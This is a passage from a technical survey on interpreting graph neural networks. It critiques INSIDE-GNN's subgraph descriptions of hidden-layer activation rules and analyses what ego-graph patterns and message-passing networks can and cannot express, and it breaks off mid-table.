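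Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues call the scores of their subgraphs rather high, but they judge them on a scale from −1 to 0.25, whose lower limit should be −0.25. Even the corrected scale would make the scores look too good, because the method reports the best of many candidate subgraphs and its scores will hardly ever be negative. The scores should instead be compared with $p(1-p)$ for the rule in question, but the paper doesn't give $p$.

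The house rule can score 0.24 only if $p$, the share of nodes that activate it, is between 40 and 60 per cent. BA2 has about 25,000 nodes, so the rule would have to hold at 10,000 or more of them. It occurs in only 490 graphs of 25 nodes each, so it would have to hold at an average of at least 20 nodes per graph, but a house has only two floor nodes. The score must therefore come from a selection of nodes with a much larger share of positive examples, although the paper doesn't mention one.

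A description can score well on a balanced sample even if many of the nodes that fit it in the full dataset don't activate the rule. Suppose a description is true of 98 per cent of the activating nodes and 2 per cent of the others. Its WRAcc in a balanced sample is 0.24. If only 200 of every 10,000 nodes in the full dataset activate the rule, the description is true of 196 activating nodes and 196 others, so half of the nodes that fit it don't activate the rule.

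### Toxic groups in Mutagen

For Mutagen, the method found subgraphs that a chemist would recognise. Chemists call a structure that tends to make molecules toxic a toxicophore, and three of the subgraphs are toxicophores or parts of them:

- a nitrogen with two hydrogens, which is part of an aromatic amine,
- a nitrogen with two oxygens, which is a nitro group, and
- a group of six carbons, which is part of a bay region or K-region, two kinds of site on the edge of fused carbon rings.

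This is encouraging, since the network was not given any information about toxicophores. But the fragments are much less specific than the toxicophores they belong to. A nitrogen with two hydrogens also occurs in amines without an aromatic ring, and six connected carbons occur in a large share of organic molecules.

The match is also weaker evidence about the hidden features than it seems. The method selects rules that hold mostly in one class. If a rule holds mostly in mutagenic molecules, fragments common in those molecules will tend to be common around its nodes, whether or not the components respond to those fragments. Recognisable chemistry therefore shows that the rules follow the classes, which the selection already ensured, but not exactly what activates the components.

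In the follow-up paper, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe two rules strongly linked to mutagenicity, one by a fragment of a bay region or K-region (WRAcc 0.12) and the other by part of an amine group (WRAcc 0.14). If half the ego-graphs were positive examples, $a-b$ would be 0.48 and 0.56, so the fragments would miss much of what the rules respond to. If only 14 and 17 per cent were positive, respectively, both descriptions would be almost perfect.

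### Several rules with the same subgraph

Some of the Mutagen subgraphs appear more than once, as the best description of several different rules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest three possible explanations:

- **Redundancy.** Neural networks often contain several parts that do much the same thing, so different components may respond to one feature.
- **Different centres.** One rule may hold at the carbon of a C–N bond and another at the nitrogen. The pattern C–N is true of both atoms.
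- **A weak language.** The rules may respond to different features that small subgraphs can't tell apart.

They didn't test which explanation is right. It matters, because only the last one calls for a new pattern language.

A test could start by using the activation matrix to compare the atoms at which two rules hold. Suppose each rule holds at 1,000 atoms, and 980 of these are the same. The rules are then redundant on this dataset, and there is little difference for any pattern language to describe. Repeating the comparison on new molecules would still be worthwhile, because the rules might hold at different atoms in structures that Mutagen doesn't contain.

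If the two sets of atoms differ, the next step is to give the central atom of every ego-graph a special label, such as C* for a central carbon, and mine the subgraphs again. If the unmarked centres were the problem, one rule will get the pattern C*–N and the other C–N*. This small change to the method would be useful even without the repeated subgraphs, because the graphs that different methods produce for the amine rule in the follow-up paper have different central atoms, and an unmarked pattern can't show which is right.

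If the marked patterns are still the same, we take only the atoms where exactly one of the two rules holds and look for a marked subgraph that is common around one rule's atoms and rare around the other's. If there is one, the language was adequate, and the patterns repeated because only the best subgraph was reported for each rule. This is a fourth explanation, which the paper doesn't list. If there isn't, the language is too weak to tell these two rules apart.

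Even then, a richer language might not help. Degree normalisation can make rules differ at atoms with identical ego-graphs, such as the hydrogens in hydrogen cyanide and methane.

Redundancy seems the most likely explanation for the four equivalent descriptions on BA2. Different centres can't explain them, because a list of node properties always describes the central node itself. Given their scores, at least 91 per cent of each rule's nodes must fit the shared description, whatever the share of positive examples. A house has only two floor nodes, so the four rules probably overlap a great deal. For Mutagen, the published results don't show whether redundancy is the explanation.

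### Counting the nodes that activate a rule

To check whether the rules capture what the network does, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained decision trees to reproduce its predictions. A decision tree classifies a graph by a series of threshold tests. For each graph, the tree received only the number of nodes that activate each rule. The table gives the share of test graphs on which the tree and the network agree. For comparison, it also gives the agreement from always guessing the network's more common prediction, calculated from other numbers in the paper.

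| Dataset | Always guessing the more common prediction | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Aids | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BBBP | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mutagen | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| DD | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Proteins | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The rules carry most of the information the network uses on BA2 and Aids. The result of 0.89 on BBBP is less impressive than it looks, since a constant guess gets 0.81.

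The trees use counts, whereas a rule's support depends only on whether at least one node activates it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that a rule about equally common in both classes can become highly discriminating when combined with a condition on how often it occurs in a graph. This is plausible because the network combines the vectors of all nodes before it classifies the graph, so three nitro groups can have a different effect from one.

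How much the counts contribute is unclear, because the paper includes no tree trained only on whether each rule is present. Counts also reflect the size of the molecule. If a rule holds at nearly every carbon atom, its count is roughly the number of carbons, and a tree could use that to separate large molecules from small ones. In Raj and Mileo's later rules, the thresholds are typically between one and three nodes, and a threshold of one tests only for presence. Training one tree on presence alone, and another on presence and the number of atoms, would show how much of the agreement is due to counting.

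### Masks test the rules, not their descriptions

The paper's largest experiment compares INSIDE-GNN with methods such as GNNExplainer, which mark the important part of a single graph. For each graph, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues build a mask from the nodes that activate a rule, for example these nodes with their edges, or their whole ego-graphs. They use three measures:

- *Fidelity* is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes when one removes the mask. Higher is better.
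- *Infidelity* is the share whose predicted class changes when one keeps only the mask. Lower is better.
- *Sparsity* is the share of the graph outside the mask.

(The paper also has versions of fidelity and infidelity that measure the change in predicted probability.)

On Mutagen, removing the activating nodes and their edges changes 83 per cent of the predictions, with masks that cover 27 per cent of the molecule. With masks of ten edges, INSIDE-GNN changes 60 per cent and GNNExplainer 40 per cent. INSIDE-GNN does worse on infidelity, because keeping only the activating nodes changes 29 per cent of the predictions, while GNNExplainer's continuous masks change 14 per cent. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to building each mask from a single rule.

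The comparison on fidelity favours INSIDE-GNN, because for every graph it tries the available rules and keeps the mask with the highest fidelity. Mask size also affects the scores. On BA2, the masks made of activating nodes cover 99.8 per cent of the graph, so their perfect infidelity of zero means very little. Kamal and colleagues show the same effect on BBBP, where replacing exhaustive rule search with Monte Carlo tree search doubled the average drop in probability from 0.31 to 0.62 but increased the masks from 8 to 74 per cent of the molecule. Scores from different papers may also measure different things. For example, Raj and Mileo define fidelity as the share of predictions that stay the same when one keeps only the mask, and report values of 0.88 to 0.94.

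None of these results depends on the descriptions. The masks come directly from the activating nodes, so replacing every Mutagen subgraph with a wrong one would not change the fidelity. One way to test a description is to give its subgraph to the network and see which components become active. In their follow-up work, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues measured how far the resulting vector is from a target vector with 1 for each component of the rule and 0 for the others. On the four datasets where subgraph mining worked, the mined subgraphs were only 12 to 20 per cent closer to the target than randomly generated graphs. The measure is harsh because it penalises activity outside the rule, which the rule allows.

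In the mask experiments on BA2, removing the five edges with the highest weights changed the prediction from ring to house in 84 per cent of the ring graphs. This is surprising because, as Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write, removing edges can't turn a ring into a house, which needs a triangle. The ring graphs have practically no triangles, since the average number of edges in BA2 leaves almost no room for cycles outside the motifs. The network can therefore predict "house" without any triangle, even though a triangle is part of the best description of its house rule.

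## Which hidden features can an ego-graph pattern not express?

On Mutagen, several activation rules share the same best subgraph, possibly because no subgraph can describe how the rules differ. Ego-graph patterns are defined in a way that prevents them from expressing some features, whatever the network or dataset.

### Patterns describe only what is present

Suppose a pattern $P$ has $k$ nodes, and let $B_r(v)$ be the set of nodes within $r$ edges of a node $v$. The pattern is true of $v$ if

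$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k \in B_r(v):\quad \bigwedge_{i<j} x_i \neq x_j \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i} L_i(x_i) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{\{i,j\}\in P} E(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_i(x_i)$ means that node $x_i$ has the label of the pattern's $i$-th node, and $E(x_i,x_j)$ means that an edge links $x_i$ and $x_j$. The formula holds when there are $k$ distinct nodes near $v$ with these labels and edges. Its only negations are the conditions that the nodes differ from one another, and it puts no limit on what else the ego-graph contains.

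A pattern that is true at a node $v$ stays true when we add nodes or edges to the graph and keep all existing labels. Extra edges can only shorten distances, so every node that was within $r$ edges of $v$ still is. The nodes in the old copy of the pattern are still distinct and keep their labels and edges, so the copy is still in the ego-graph. Combinations of patterns with AND and OR also stay true, because they can become false only if one of their patterns does. Features that never switch off as the graph grows are called monotone.

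To prove that no such combination expresses a feature, we need only one node that has the feature and loses it when we add something:

- *At most seven neighbours:* take a node with seven neighbours and add an eighth.
- *Exactly one carbon neighbour:* take a node with one and add a second.
- *No fluorine nearby:* attach a fluorine.

Such pairs also occur in real molecules. With hydrogens omitted, the oxygen in methanol (C–O) has exactly one carbon neighbour, while the oxygen in dimethyl ether (C–O–C) has two. Every pattern true of the first oxygen is also true of the second.

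If the graph includes hydrogens, the pattern O–H separates the two oxygens at radius 1, because only methanol's has a hydrogen neighbour. An oxygen normally can't bond to both a hydrogen and two carbons, because it forms only two bonds. But including hydrogens doesn't always help. A carbon has three neighbours in ethene (C₂H₄) and four in ethane (C₂H₆). If the graph has only node labels, as in INSIDE-GNN, ethene is a subgraph of ethane, so no pattern can express "at most three neighbours".

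With induced containment, which forbids extra edges within the copy, a pattern could express "three carbons in a row that don't form a ring". It still couldn't express "at most seven neighbours", because an eighth neighbour can be outside the copy. Allowing NOT would make this expressible, because a node has at most seven neighbours exactly when its radius-1 ego-graph does not contain a star with eight arms.

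A GCN can learn a non-monotone feature without any negative weight on a label. The component from the hydrogen cyanide example with weight 1 on nitrogen and a constant of −0.45 is one such feature. With hydrogens omitted, the nitrogen in methylamine (C–N) has one neighbour, and the component's value there is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The nitrogen in dimethylamine (C–N–C) has two neighbours, so degree normalisation reduces the first term to 0.33 and the component is inactive. Every pattern true of the first nitrogen is also true of the second, so no pattern can be true exactly where this component is active.

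Patterns can express any monotone feature, meaning one where adding nodes, edges or labels never turns a yes into a no. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) proves this for GNNs that give each node a yes-or-no answer, which includes a single component with a threshold. Every monotone GNN of this kind gives the same answers as some formula of graded modal logic without NOT. These formulas combine labels using AND, OR and "at least $n$ neighbours have this property".

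The proof starts from the fact that a network with $L$ layers gives the same output at a node in a graph as on that node's unfolding tree of height $L$. A tree that the network accepts is minimal if no smaller accepted tree fits inside it. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show that there are only finitely many minimal trees. Each one translates into a formula, and joining these formulas with OR describes the whole feature. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026), by the same two authors, shows that the argument for finitely many minimal trees fails without the limit on height.

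These trees are not quite ego-graph patterns, because a walk in the tree may return to where it started. Methanol's carbon has an oxygen neighbour that has a carbon neighbour, but both carbons are the same atom, so methanol doesn't contain the pattern C–O–C. We can still rewrite each tree as a finite list of patterns with a marked centre, one for each way its nodes can coincide.

### Other gaps in the language

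An ego-graph pattern cannot express **proportions**, such as "at least half the neighbours are oxygens". With hydrogens omitted, the carbon next to the oxygen in ethanol has one carbon and one oxygen neighbour, so it meets this condition. The corresponding carbon in isopropanol has a second carbon neighbour, so only a third of its neighbours are oxygens. But the first carbon's ego-graph is part of the second's, so any pattern that matches the first also matches the second.

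In graphs where nodes can have many neighbours, no finite combination of patterns can express which colour most of a node's neighbours have, even with NOT. If the patterns have at most $k$ nodes, the combination can't distinguish a node with $k$ red and $k+1$ blue neighbours from one with $k+1$ red and $k$ blue, when there are no edges among the neighbours. At radius 1, both ego-graphs contain the same patterns of up to $k$ nodes. In molecules, atoms have so few neighbours that one could list every case.

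An unmarked pattern like C–N doesn't show which atom is at the centre, so unmarked patterns can't distinguish two atoms with the same ego-graph, even with NOT. Atoms share an ego-graph more often in deeper layers, where the ego-graphs are larger. For example, toluene is a ring of six carbons with a seventh attached. At radius 3, the ego-graph of every ring carbon except the one opposite the attachment is the whole molecule, so any unmarked pattern is true of all five or none of them. Marking the centre lets a pattern distinguish the carbon with three neighbours from the four with two.

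A single pattern cannot express alternatives. Suppose a rule holds at carbons attached to either fluorine or chlorine, in equal numbers. The pattern C–F matches only half of them, so it can reach at most half the highest possible WRAcc. The pattern language also has no wildcard. "Any atom with two oxygen neighbours" covers the nitrogen of a nitro group, the carbon of a carboxyl group and the sulphur of a sulphone, but a single pattern must specify the middle atom. Both features are monotone, so several patterns joined with OR can express them, but the list can get long. With seven atom types, a pattern with three wildcards stands for up to 343 ordinary patterns.

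**Numerical attributes.** A pattern can't express a numerical condition, such as "partial charge below −0.5", unless someone first divides the values into labelled bins. Without bins, two oxygen atoms with charges of −0.3 and −0.6 both just have the label O. This limit didn't affect the INSIDE-GNN experiments, where the networks received only labels.

An ego-graph pattern can't express **how strongly a component activates**. For example, a GCN component with weight 1 on oxygen and no constant has the value 0.50 at the carbon of formaldehyde (C–O without hydrogens) and 0.82 at the carbon of carbon dioxide. The pattern "an oxygen within one bond" describes the active nodes perfectly, but the next layer receives the two different values and can treat the carbons differently. The activation matrix reduces both values to 1, so a richer pattern language can't recover the difference from it.

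### Do trained networks learn such features?

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used the numerical language to find hidden features in their own network for BA2 that an ego-graph pattern cannot express. These include "degree 3" and the absence of triangles nearby, which are not monotone.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) tests for monotonicity more directly. Its networks predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, where nodes are entities and edges of different types are relations. The paper checks whether any rule of the form "if this pattern is present, the network predicts that fact" holds on every possible graph.

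To prove that a rule fails, they attach a chain of new nodes to the node in question and connect many more new nodes to the chain's far end. For some outputs, which they call unbounded, each further node lowers the value by a fixed amount once enough have been added. The output eventually falls below its threshold, whatever pattern is present. In the networks they trained in the usual way, every output was unbounded, so no pattern guaranteed any prediction, even when they had generated the facts to be predicted from monotone rules.

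The result is strict because a single counterexample refutes a rule, even if it needs far more neighbours than any node in the data has. In molecules, where atoms form few bonds, such a graph may be impossible. The networks also sum messages without degree normalisation, and the test covers their outputs, not their hidden layers. When Morris and colleagues set small weights to zero during training, more outputs became monotone, but accuracy fell.

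### A language with NOT and exact counts

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, used a language that can express absences and exact counts to describe what hidden components respond to. For each component, which they call a neuron, they searched for a description of the nodes where it was active. The descriptions consist of base concepts chosen by hand for each dataset.

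| Base concept | True of a node if | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| is(X) | it has label X | MUTAG, PROTEINS |
| next-to(X, Y, …) | its neighbours include all these labels | MUTAG, PROTEINS |
| nb-next-to(X, Y, …) | one of its neighbours has neighbours with all these labels | PROTEINS |
| degree-is(n) | it has exactly n neighbours | MUTAG |
| nb-degree-is(n) | one of its neighbours has exactly n neighbours | MUTAG |
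| degree-greater(n) | it has more than n neighbours | IMDB-Binary, Reddit-Binary |
| nb-degree-greater(m, n) | at least m of its neighbours have more than n neighbours | IMDB-Binary, Reddit-Binary |
| nb-degree-equal(m, n) | at least m of its neighbours have exactly n neighbours | Reddit-Binary |

MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and PROTEINS contains protein structures. IMDB-Binary graphs link actors who have worked together and are classed as action or romance. Reddit-Binary graphs link users who reply to one another, in either question-and-answer or discussion threads. The networks have two or three layers of 64 components each. Most are graph isomorphism networks, which sum the neighbours' vectors without normalising them, but the Reddit-Binary network is a GCN.

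The beam search combines base concepts with AND and OR, and it can negate any base concept with NOT. It adds one base concept at a time and keeps the ten best candidates.

The score for one graph is the product of two fractions. The first is the overlap, which is the number of nodes where both the concept is true and the component is above a threshold, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. The second is the share of the component's total activation that falls on nodes where the concept is true. Suppose a component has values 3, 3, 2 and 1 at the four atoms where it is above its threshold, and its values elsewhere add up to 1. A concept is true of the first three atoms and of two others where the component is zero. The overlap is 3/6 and the share of activation is 8/10, so the score is 0.40.

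The method averages this over all graphs and uses the threshold that gives the best result, whereas INSIDE-GNN fixes the threshold at zero. A perfect description scores close to 1 however rare the feature is, so scores are easier to compare than WRAcc values.

### What the components responded to

Almost all active neurons in the IMDB-Binary network depended on a node's degree, and many had a perfect score of 1. Neuron 21 was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and was a strong sign of the action class. Neuron 12 had a similar limit of five neighbours but was a strong sign of romance. The exact limits are uncertain because the base concepts for this dataset include only odd numbers, so a neuron that responded to nodes with at most six neighbours would be matched to five or seven.

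Ego-graph patterns would do especially badly on IMDB-Binary, both because these features are upper limits and because of how the graphs are structured. Each graph is the network around one actor, who is linked to everyone else in it, so any two nodes are at most two edges apart. From layer 2 onwards, every node's ego-graph is therefore the whole graph, and an unmarked pattern is true of either all the nodes in a graph or none of them.

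In the MUTAG network, neuron 28 responded to atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and have exactly one carbon neighbour. In terms of the base concepts, we can write this as

NOT is(F) AND NOT is(Cl) AND next-to(C) AND NOT next-to(C, C).

Describing one component requires a marked centre, excluded labels and an exact count, and an ego-graph pattern has none of these. Another component seemed to detect any part of a molecule outside carbon rings and NO₂ groups. In the PROTEINS dataset, one component was active in regions with many nodes of type A and suppressed in regions with many nodes of type C.

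At least three MUTAG components were roughly NO₂ detectors with slightly different best descriptions. INSIDE-GNN might have given all three the same subgraph. The differences could be real distinctions that the richer language can express, or they could come from a search that chooses among many nearly equal candidates. Xuanyuan and colleagues regard these components as redundant.

Many components remained only partly described even with NOT and exact counts, so a lack of negation can't be the cause. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the best scores clustered around 0.5, and the components with the most influence on the classification were typically in this middle range. One reason may be that the base concepts cover only what is within two edges of a node, while the last hidden layer can depend on nodes three edges away. The base concepts also include no rings, so when Xuanyuan and colleagues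 call a component a carbon-ring detector, they are relying partly on pictures of where it is active. A subgraph pattern can express a ring directly, so each language can express features that the other can't.

Longer training made the components harder to describe. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks for 1 to 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged the best score of each component in the last layer. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but the average score was much lower after 400. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved during the first 50 epochs while the average score fell only a little. After that, the score dropped sharply and accuracy improved little.

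They suggest a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they measure interpretability by how well a fixed, hand-chosen list of concepts fits. With more training, components may come to represent features that are missing from the list but that a different list might describe well. The same objection applies to their ten-layer networks, where scores fell with depth. A component in layer 10 can depend on nodes far beyond the reach of any base concept.

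Examining components separately is also a limitation. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained small networks on graphs whose classes depend on rings of three to six nodes. For each ring size, they then looked for the direction in the last node-level layer that best indicates membership of a ring of that size. The layer had 16 components, more than enough for four independent directions, but in 88 per cent of the GCNs with mean pooling, at least two ring sizes had almost the same direction. A component that responds to several such features will have no simple description in any language. Rules over sets of components can sometimes separate features that a single component mixes, which favours INSIDE-GNN's approach.

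### When subgraph explanations are uninformative

The weaknesses of subgraphs also affect explanations of whole predictions. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied networks that select a subgraph of the input and classify the graph using only that subgraph. They proved that, under idealised conditions including perfect accuracy, the usual training objectives favour the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

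Two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations whenever their outputs match. Suppose one classifier tests whether a graph has at least one edge, and the other tests whether every node has an edge. If both output yes, any single edge is a trivial explanation for either classifier, and if both output no, any single node is. Collecting explanations from many graphs therefore doesn't help tell the classifiers apart.

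The explanation can also miss the reason for an answer. The second classifier answers no for the usual graph of sodium acetate because the sodium ion has no bonds. But the classifier would also answer no if given any other atom on its own, so each of those atoms is an equally good trivial explanation.

A prime implicant is a stricter kind of explanation, a minimal subgraph that keeps the answer the same no matter how much of the original graph you add back. For "every node has an edge", this is a set of edges that touches every node. Such a set is informative but grows with the graph, and prime implicants are hard to find in general.

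For tasks that depend on the presence of a motif, such as a nitro group, the two kinds of explanation are the same. Azzolin and colleagues state this for every formula that asserts only that certain nodes exist, including formulas that forbid edges between them. If a formula forbids edges, the result holds only if explanations must be induced subgraphs. Otherwise, two bonds of a cyclopropane ring could be the trivial explanation for "three carbons in a row that don't form a ring", and adding the third bond back would change the answer.

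Even for motifs, a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness as Azzolin and colleagues define it. Their measure combines sufficiency, which is high if changes outside the explanation leave the answer the same, with necessity, which is high if changes inside it alter the answer. If a molecule has two nitro groups and the explanation contains one, removing that one doesn't change the answer to "is there a nitro group?", so necessity and faithfulness are both zero.

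INSIDE-GNN is partly protected against uninformative subgraphs because it compares nodes that activate a rule with nodes that don't. A single bond would be about equally common in both groups, so it would score close to zero. The low score would show that the description is poor, but it wouldn't provide a better one.

Azzolin and colleagues also tested a remedy. They added a second channel to the network, a linear rule on the sum of all node features, and the network learned during training how to combine it with the subgraph channel. They tried this on three synthetic tasks with two types of subgraph network. The table gives the accuracies for one type, GSAT, with the second channel added.

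| Task | Both channels | Without the subgraph channel | Without the rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two colours is more common? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Are there a cycle and at least two red nodes? | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Which of three motifs is present? | 93% | 34% | 93% |

Removing a channel shows which one the combined network relies on, but not whether a subgraph network can solve the task alone. GSAT trained without the rule channel reached 99 per cent accuracy on the colour task. Its subgraphs did not show that it was comparing two counts, although the weights of the linear rule did show this comparison.

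On the Aids molecules, one of the datasets for which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used subgraph descriptions, Azzolin and colleagues found that a GNN can get a perfect score from a simple rule on the number of atoms. If the network adds up a component's values over the whole molecule, it can get this number from a hidden component that is active at every atom, so no component has to represent the number itself. The best description of the always-active component is "any atom", which has a WRAcc of zero because there are no inactive atoms to compare with.

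## Which ego-graph patterns can a network not detect?

Two nodes can have ego-graphs with different patterns and still get the same vector from every message-passing network. A pattern that distinguishes two such nodes may fit a hidden feature very well on one dataset, but the network can't be computing it.

### Unfolding trees and colour refinement

The unfolding tree of a node has that node at its root and one child for each of its neighbours. Each child has one child for each of its own neighbours, and so on to the chosen depth. Those neighbours include the child's parent in the tree, so the same node can appear many times. For the hydrogen in hydrogen cyanide, the tree of depth 2 has H at the root, C below it, and H and N below the C. The lower H is the same atom as the root, but the tree doesn't record this.

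Colour refinement, also called the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, compares such trees without drawing them. Each node's first colour $c_0$ is its label. In round $t$, its new colour combines its old colour with the old colours of its neighbours:

$$c_t(v) = \bigl(c_{t-1}(v),\ \{\!\{\,c_{t-1}(u) : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\,\}\!\}\bigr)$$

The double braces stand for a multiset, which ignores order but keeps repetitions. Two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their unfolding trees of depth $t$ are identical.

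Nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds also have the same vector after $t$ layers. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020), in *Let's Agree to Degree*, prove this by induction for every network whose messages depend only on the vectors of the two nodes involved. Suppose it holds up to layer $t-1$, and nodes $v$ and $w$ have the same colour after round $t$. Then $v$ and $w$ had the same colour after round $t-1$, and we can pair each neighbour of $v$ with a neighbour of $w$ that had the same colour after that round. By assumption, $v$ and $w$ had the same vector after layer $t-1$, and so did the two neighbours in each pair. So $v$ and $w$ receive the same messages, and get the same sum and the same new vector.

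In a GCN the messages also depend on how many neighbours each node has. The argument still works, but it needs a tree one level deeper.

### A triangle and a hexagon

In an unlabelled triangle and an unlabelled hexagon, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. All nine nodes have the same unfolding tree at every depth, so no message-passing network can tell them apart, however many layers it has.

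This is easy to check for a GCN. Every node has $d = 3$, so the layer multiplies the node's own vector and both neighbours' vectors by 1/3. Because all nodes start with the same vector $h$, the three terms add up to $h$, and every node gets $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh)$.

A readout that sums the node vectors can still tell the two graphs apart, because one has three nodes and the other has six. But it can't tell one hexagon from two separate triangles.

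Real molecules show the same effect. In cyclopropane and cyclohexane, which are rings of three and six carbons, every carbon has two carbon and two hydrogen neighbours, and every hydrogen has one carbon neighbour. So the network gives the carbons of both molecules the same vector, even when the graph includes the hydrogens.

Like the triangle, the chain C–C–C–C is a pattern that a network can't detect. At radius 2, it is true of every carbon in cyclohexane and of none in cyclopropane, which has only three carbons. A subgraph pattern requires four different carbons. The unfolding tree contains walks through four carbons in both molecules, but it doesn't show whether those carbons are all different.

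Even when atoms are labelled, a network can be unable to detect a pattern with a single edge. Oxaziridine has a ring made of one carbon, one nitrogen and one oxygen. A six-membered ring can repeat that sequence as C, N, O, C, N, O, with the same hydrogens on each atom. In both rings, each oxygen has one carbon and one nitrogen neighbour, and the trees are again the same at every depth. But the oxygen's two neighbours are bonded to each other only in the small ring, so the pattern C–N appears in the oxygen's radius-1 ego-graph only there.

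### A house without a triangle

The house motif in BA2 has two floor nodes, two roof corners and a tip. Its bipartite double cover is a graph with ten nodes that we can construct in two steps:

1. Make a black and a white copy of every node.
2. For every edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ of the house, link black $u$ to white $v$ and white $u$ to black $v$.

The result is a hexagon with a square attached to each of two opposite sides. Every edge links a black node to a white one, so every cycle has even length. The graph therefore has no triangle, and so no house.

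Each copy has as many neighbours as the original node, and they are copies of the original's neighbours. Colour refinement gives the original and both its copies the same colour in every round:

| Nodes of the house | Neighbours | Degree, known after round 1 | Neighbours' degrees, known after round 2 | Copies in the double cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two floor nodes | Floor node, corner | 2 | 2, 3 | 4 |
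| Two roof corners | Floor node, corner, tip | 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Tip | Two corners | 2 | 3, 3 | 2 |

After round 2 there are three colours, and further rounds don't split them. A network can learn to recognise a floor node by the degrees around it, but it will then also respond to the four copies of that node in a graph without a house.

Every graph has a double cover, in which each copy of a node keeps the node's label. The double cover of a triangle is a hexagon, and the double cover of a five-node ring is a ten-node ring.

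### What the theorems say

In 2019, Xu and colleagues (*How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*) and Christopher Morris and colleagues (*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*) independently proved that if a GNN distinguishes two nodes, colour refinement distinguishes them too. This holds on any graph and for any weights, as long as the messages don't use the nodes' degrees or any other extra information.

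The converse needs stronger conditions. Xu and colleagues designed the graph isomorphism network, which can match colour refinement on every graph, but their proof relies on components that can approximate arbitrary functions. Morris and colleagues used simpler layers and matched colour refinement on one fixed graph at a time. With ReLU, they needed two layers for each round of refinement, which Geerts and colleagues later reduced to one. These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

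Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, asked which patterns a network can count. By their definition, a class of networks can count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different numbers of copies, some network in the class gives different outputs. They proved that message-passing networks

- cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, and
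- can count ordinary copies of star-shaped patterns, in which every edge meets at one central node.

The proof of the negative result takes two copies of the pattern and chooses two nodes, 1 and 2, that the pattern doesn't link. One graph adds the missing edge inside each copy, which destroys both induced copies. The other adds two edges crosswise, from node 1 of each copy to node 2 of the other, which leaves both intact. The trees are the same in both graphs, so a network can't even detect whether a graph contains a copy. If the pattern has no missing edge, as in a triangle, the proof instead removes an edge from each copy and reconnects the loose ends crosswise, which turns two triangles into a hexagon.

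The negative result concerns induced copies, but INSIDE-GNN uses ordinary containment, so the result doesn't rule out all its larger patterns. A chain of three carbons has no induced copy in two triangles, but it has six ordinary copies there, the same number as in a hexagon. A network can count these ordinary copies because the chain is a star. If every two nodes in a pattern are linked, as in a triangle, induced and ordinary copies are the same, and the negative result applies directly. For graphs without labels, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Arvind and colleagues that colour refinement can count ordinary copies only of stars and of pairs of separate edges.

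A third theorem gives an exact criterion. Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved it in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, and Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026), in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, restate it. It concerns graded modal logic, this time with NOT allowed. For example, the formula

$$\mathrm{N} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\,\mathrm{O}$$

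is true of a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours. The theorem has two parts:

- Every formula of graded modal logic has a GNN with sum aggregation and ReLU that gives the same answer at every node of every graph.
- If a GNN with sum aggregation computes a property that first-order logic can define, then graded modal logic can define it too.

First-order logic can define every ego-graph pattern, because a pattern only requires that certain nodes exist with certain labels and edges. A network with sum aggregation can therefore detect a pattern on all graphs exactly when some graded modal formula is equivalent to it. No graded modal formula is equivalent to "this node is in a triangle", because such a formula has the same truth value at any two nodes with the same unfolding tree.

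A ReLU network can check some properties that first-order logic can't define, but not all of them. It can check whether a node has more red than blue neighbours, but Soeteman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network with sum aggregation can check, on all graphs, whether a node has an even number of neighbours. Colour refinement reveals the number of neighbours after one round, so there are tree-visible properties that a ReLU network can't check.

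### What a GCN layer sees of an ego-graph

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues match the radius of the ego-graph to the layer. This excludes labels that can't have reached the centre, but it doesn't exclude every edge that can't have affected it. An ego-graph of radius $\ell$ includes edges between two nodes that are both $\ell$ steps from the centre, and a walk from the centre can cross such an edge only in step $\ell+1$. Layer 1 therefore can't detect the edge that closes a triangle. With more layers, the walk can cross that edge, but the tree still doesn't show whether the walk has returned to a node it already visited.

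Degree normalisation also lets in information from *outside* the ego-graph, as with the hydrogens of hydrogen cyanide and methane. Geerts and colleagues give another example, a graph with six nodes. With elements as labels, their graph is the chain H₂N–C–C–N. Both carbons have one carbon and one nitrogen neighbour, so they have the same colour after one round and the same radius-1 ego-graph, even if we mark the centre. But the nitrogens have different numbers of neighbours:

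| Carbon | Neighbours of its nitrogen | Factor on the nitrogen's vector |
|---|---|---|
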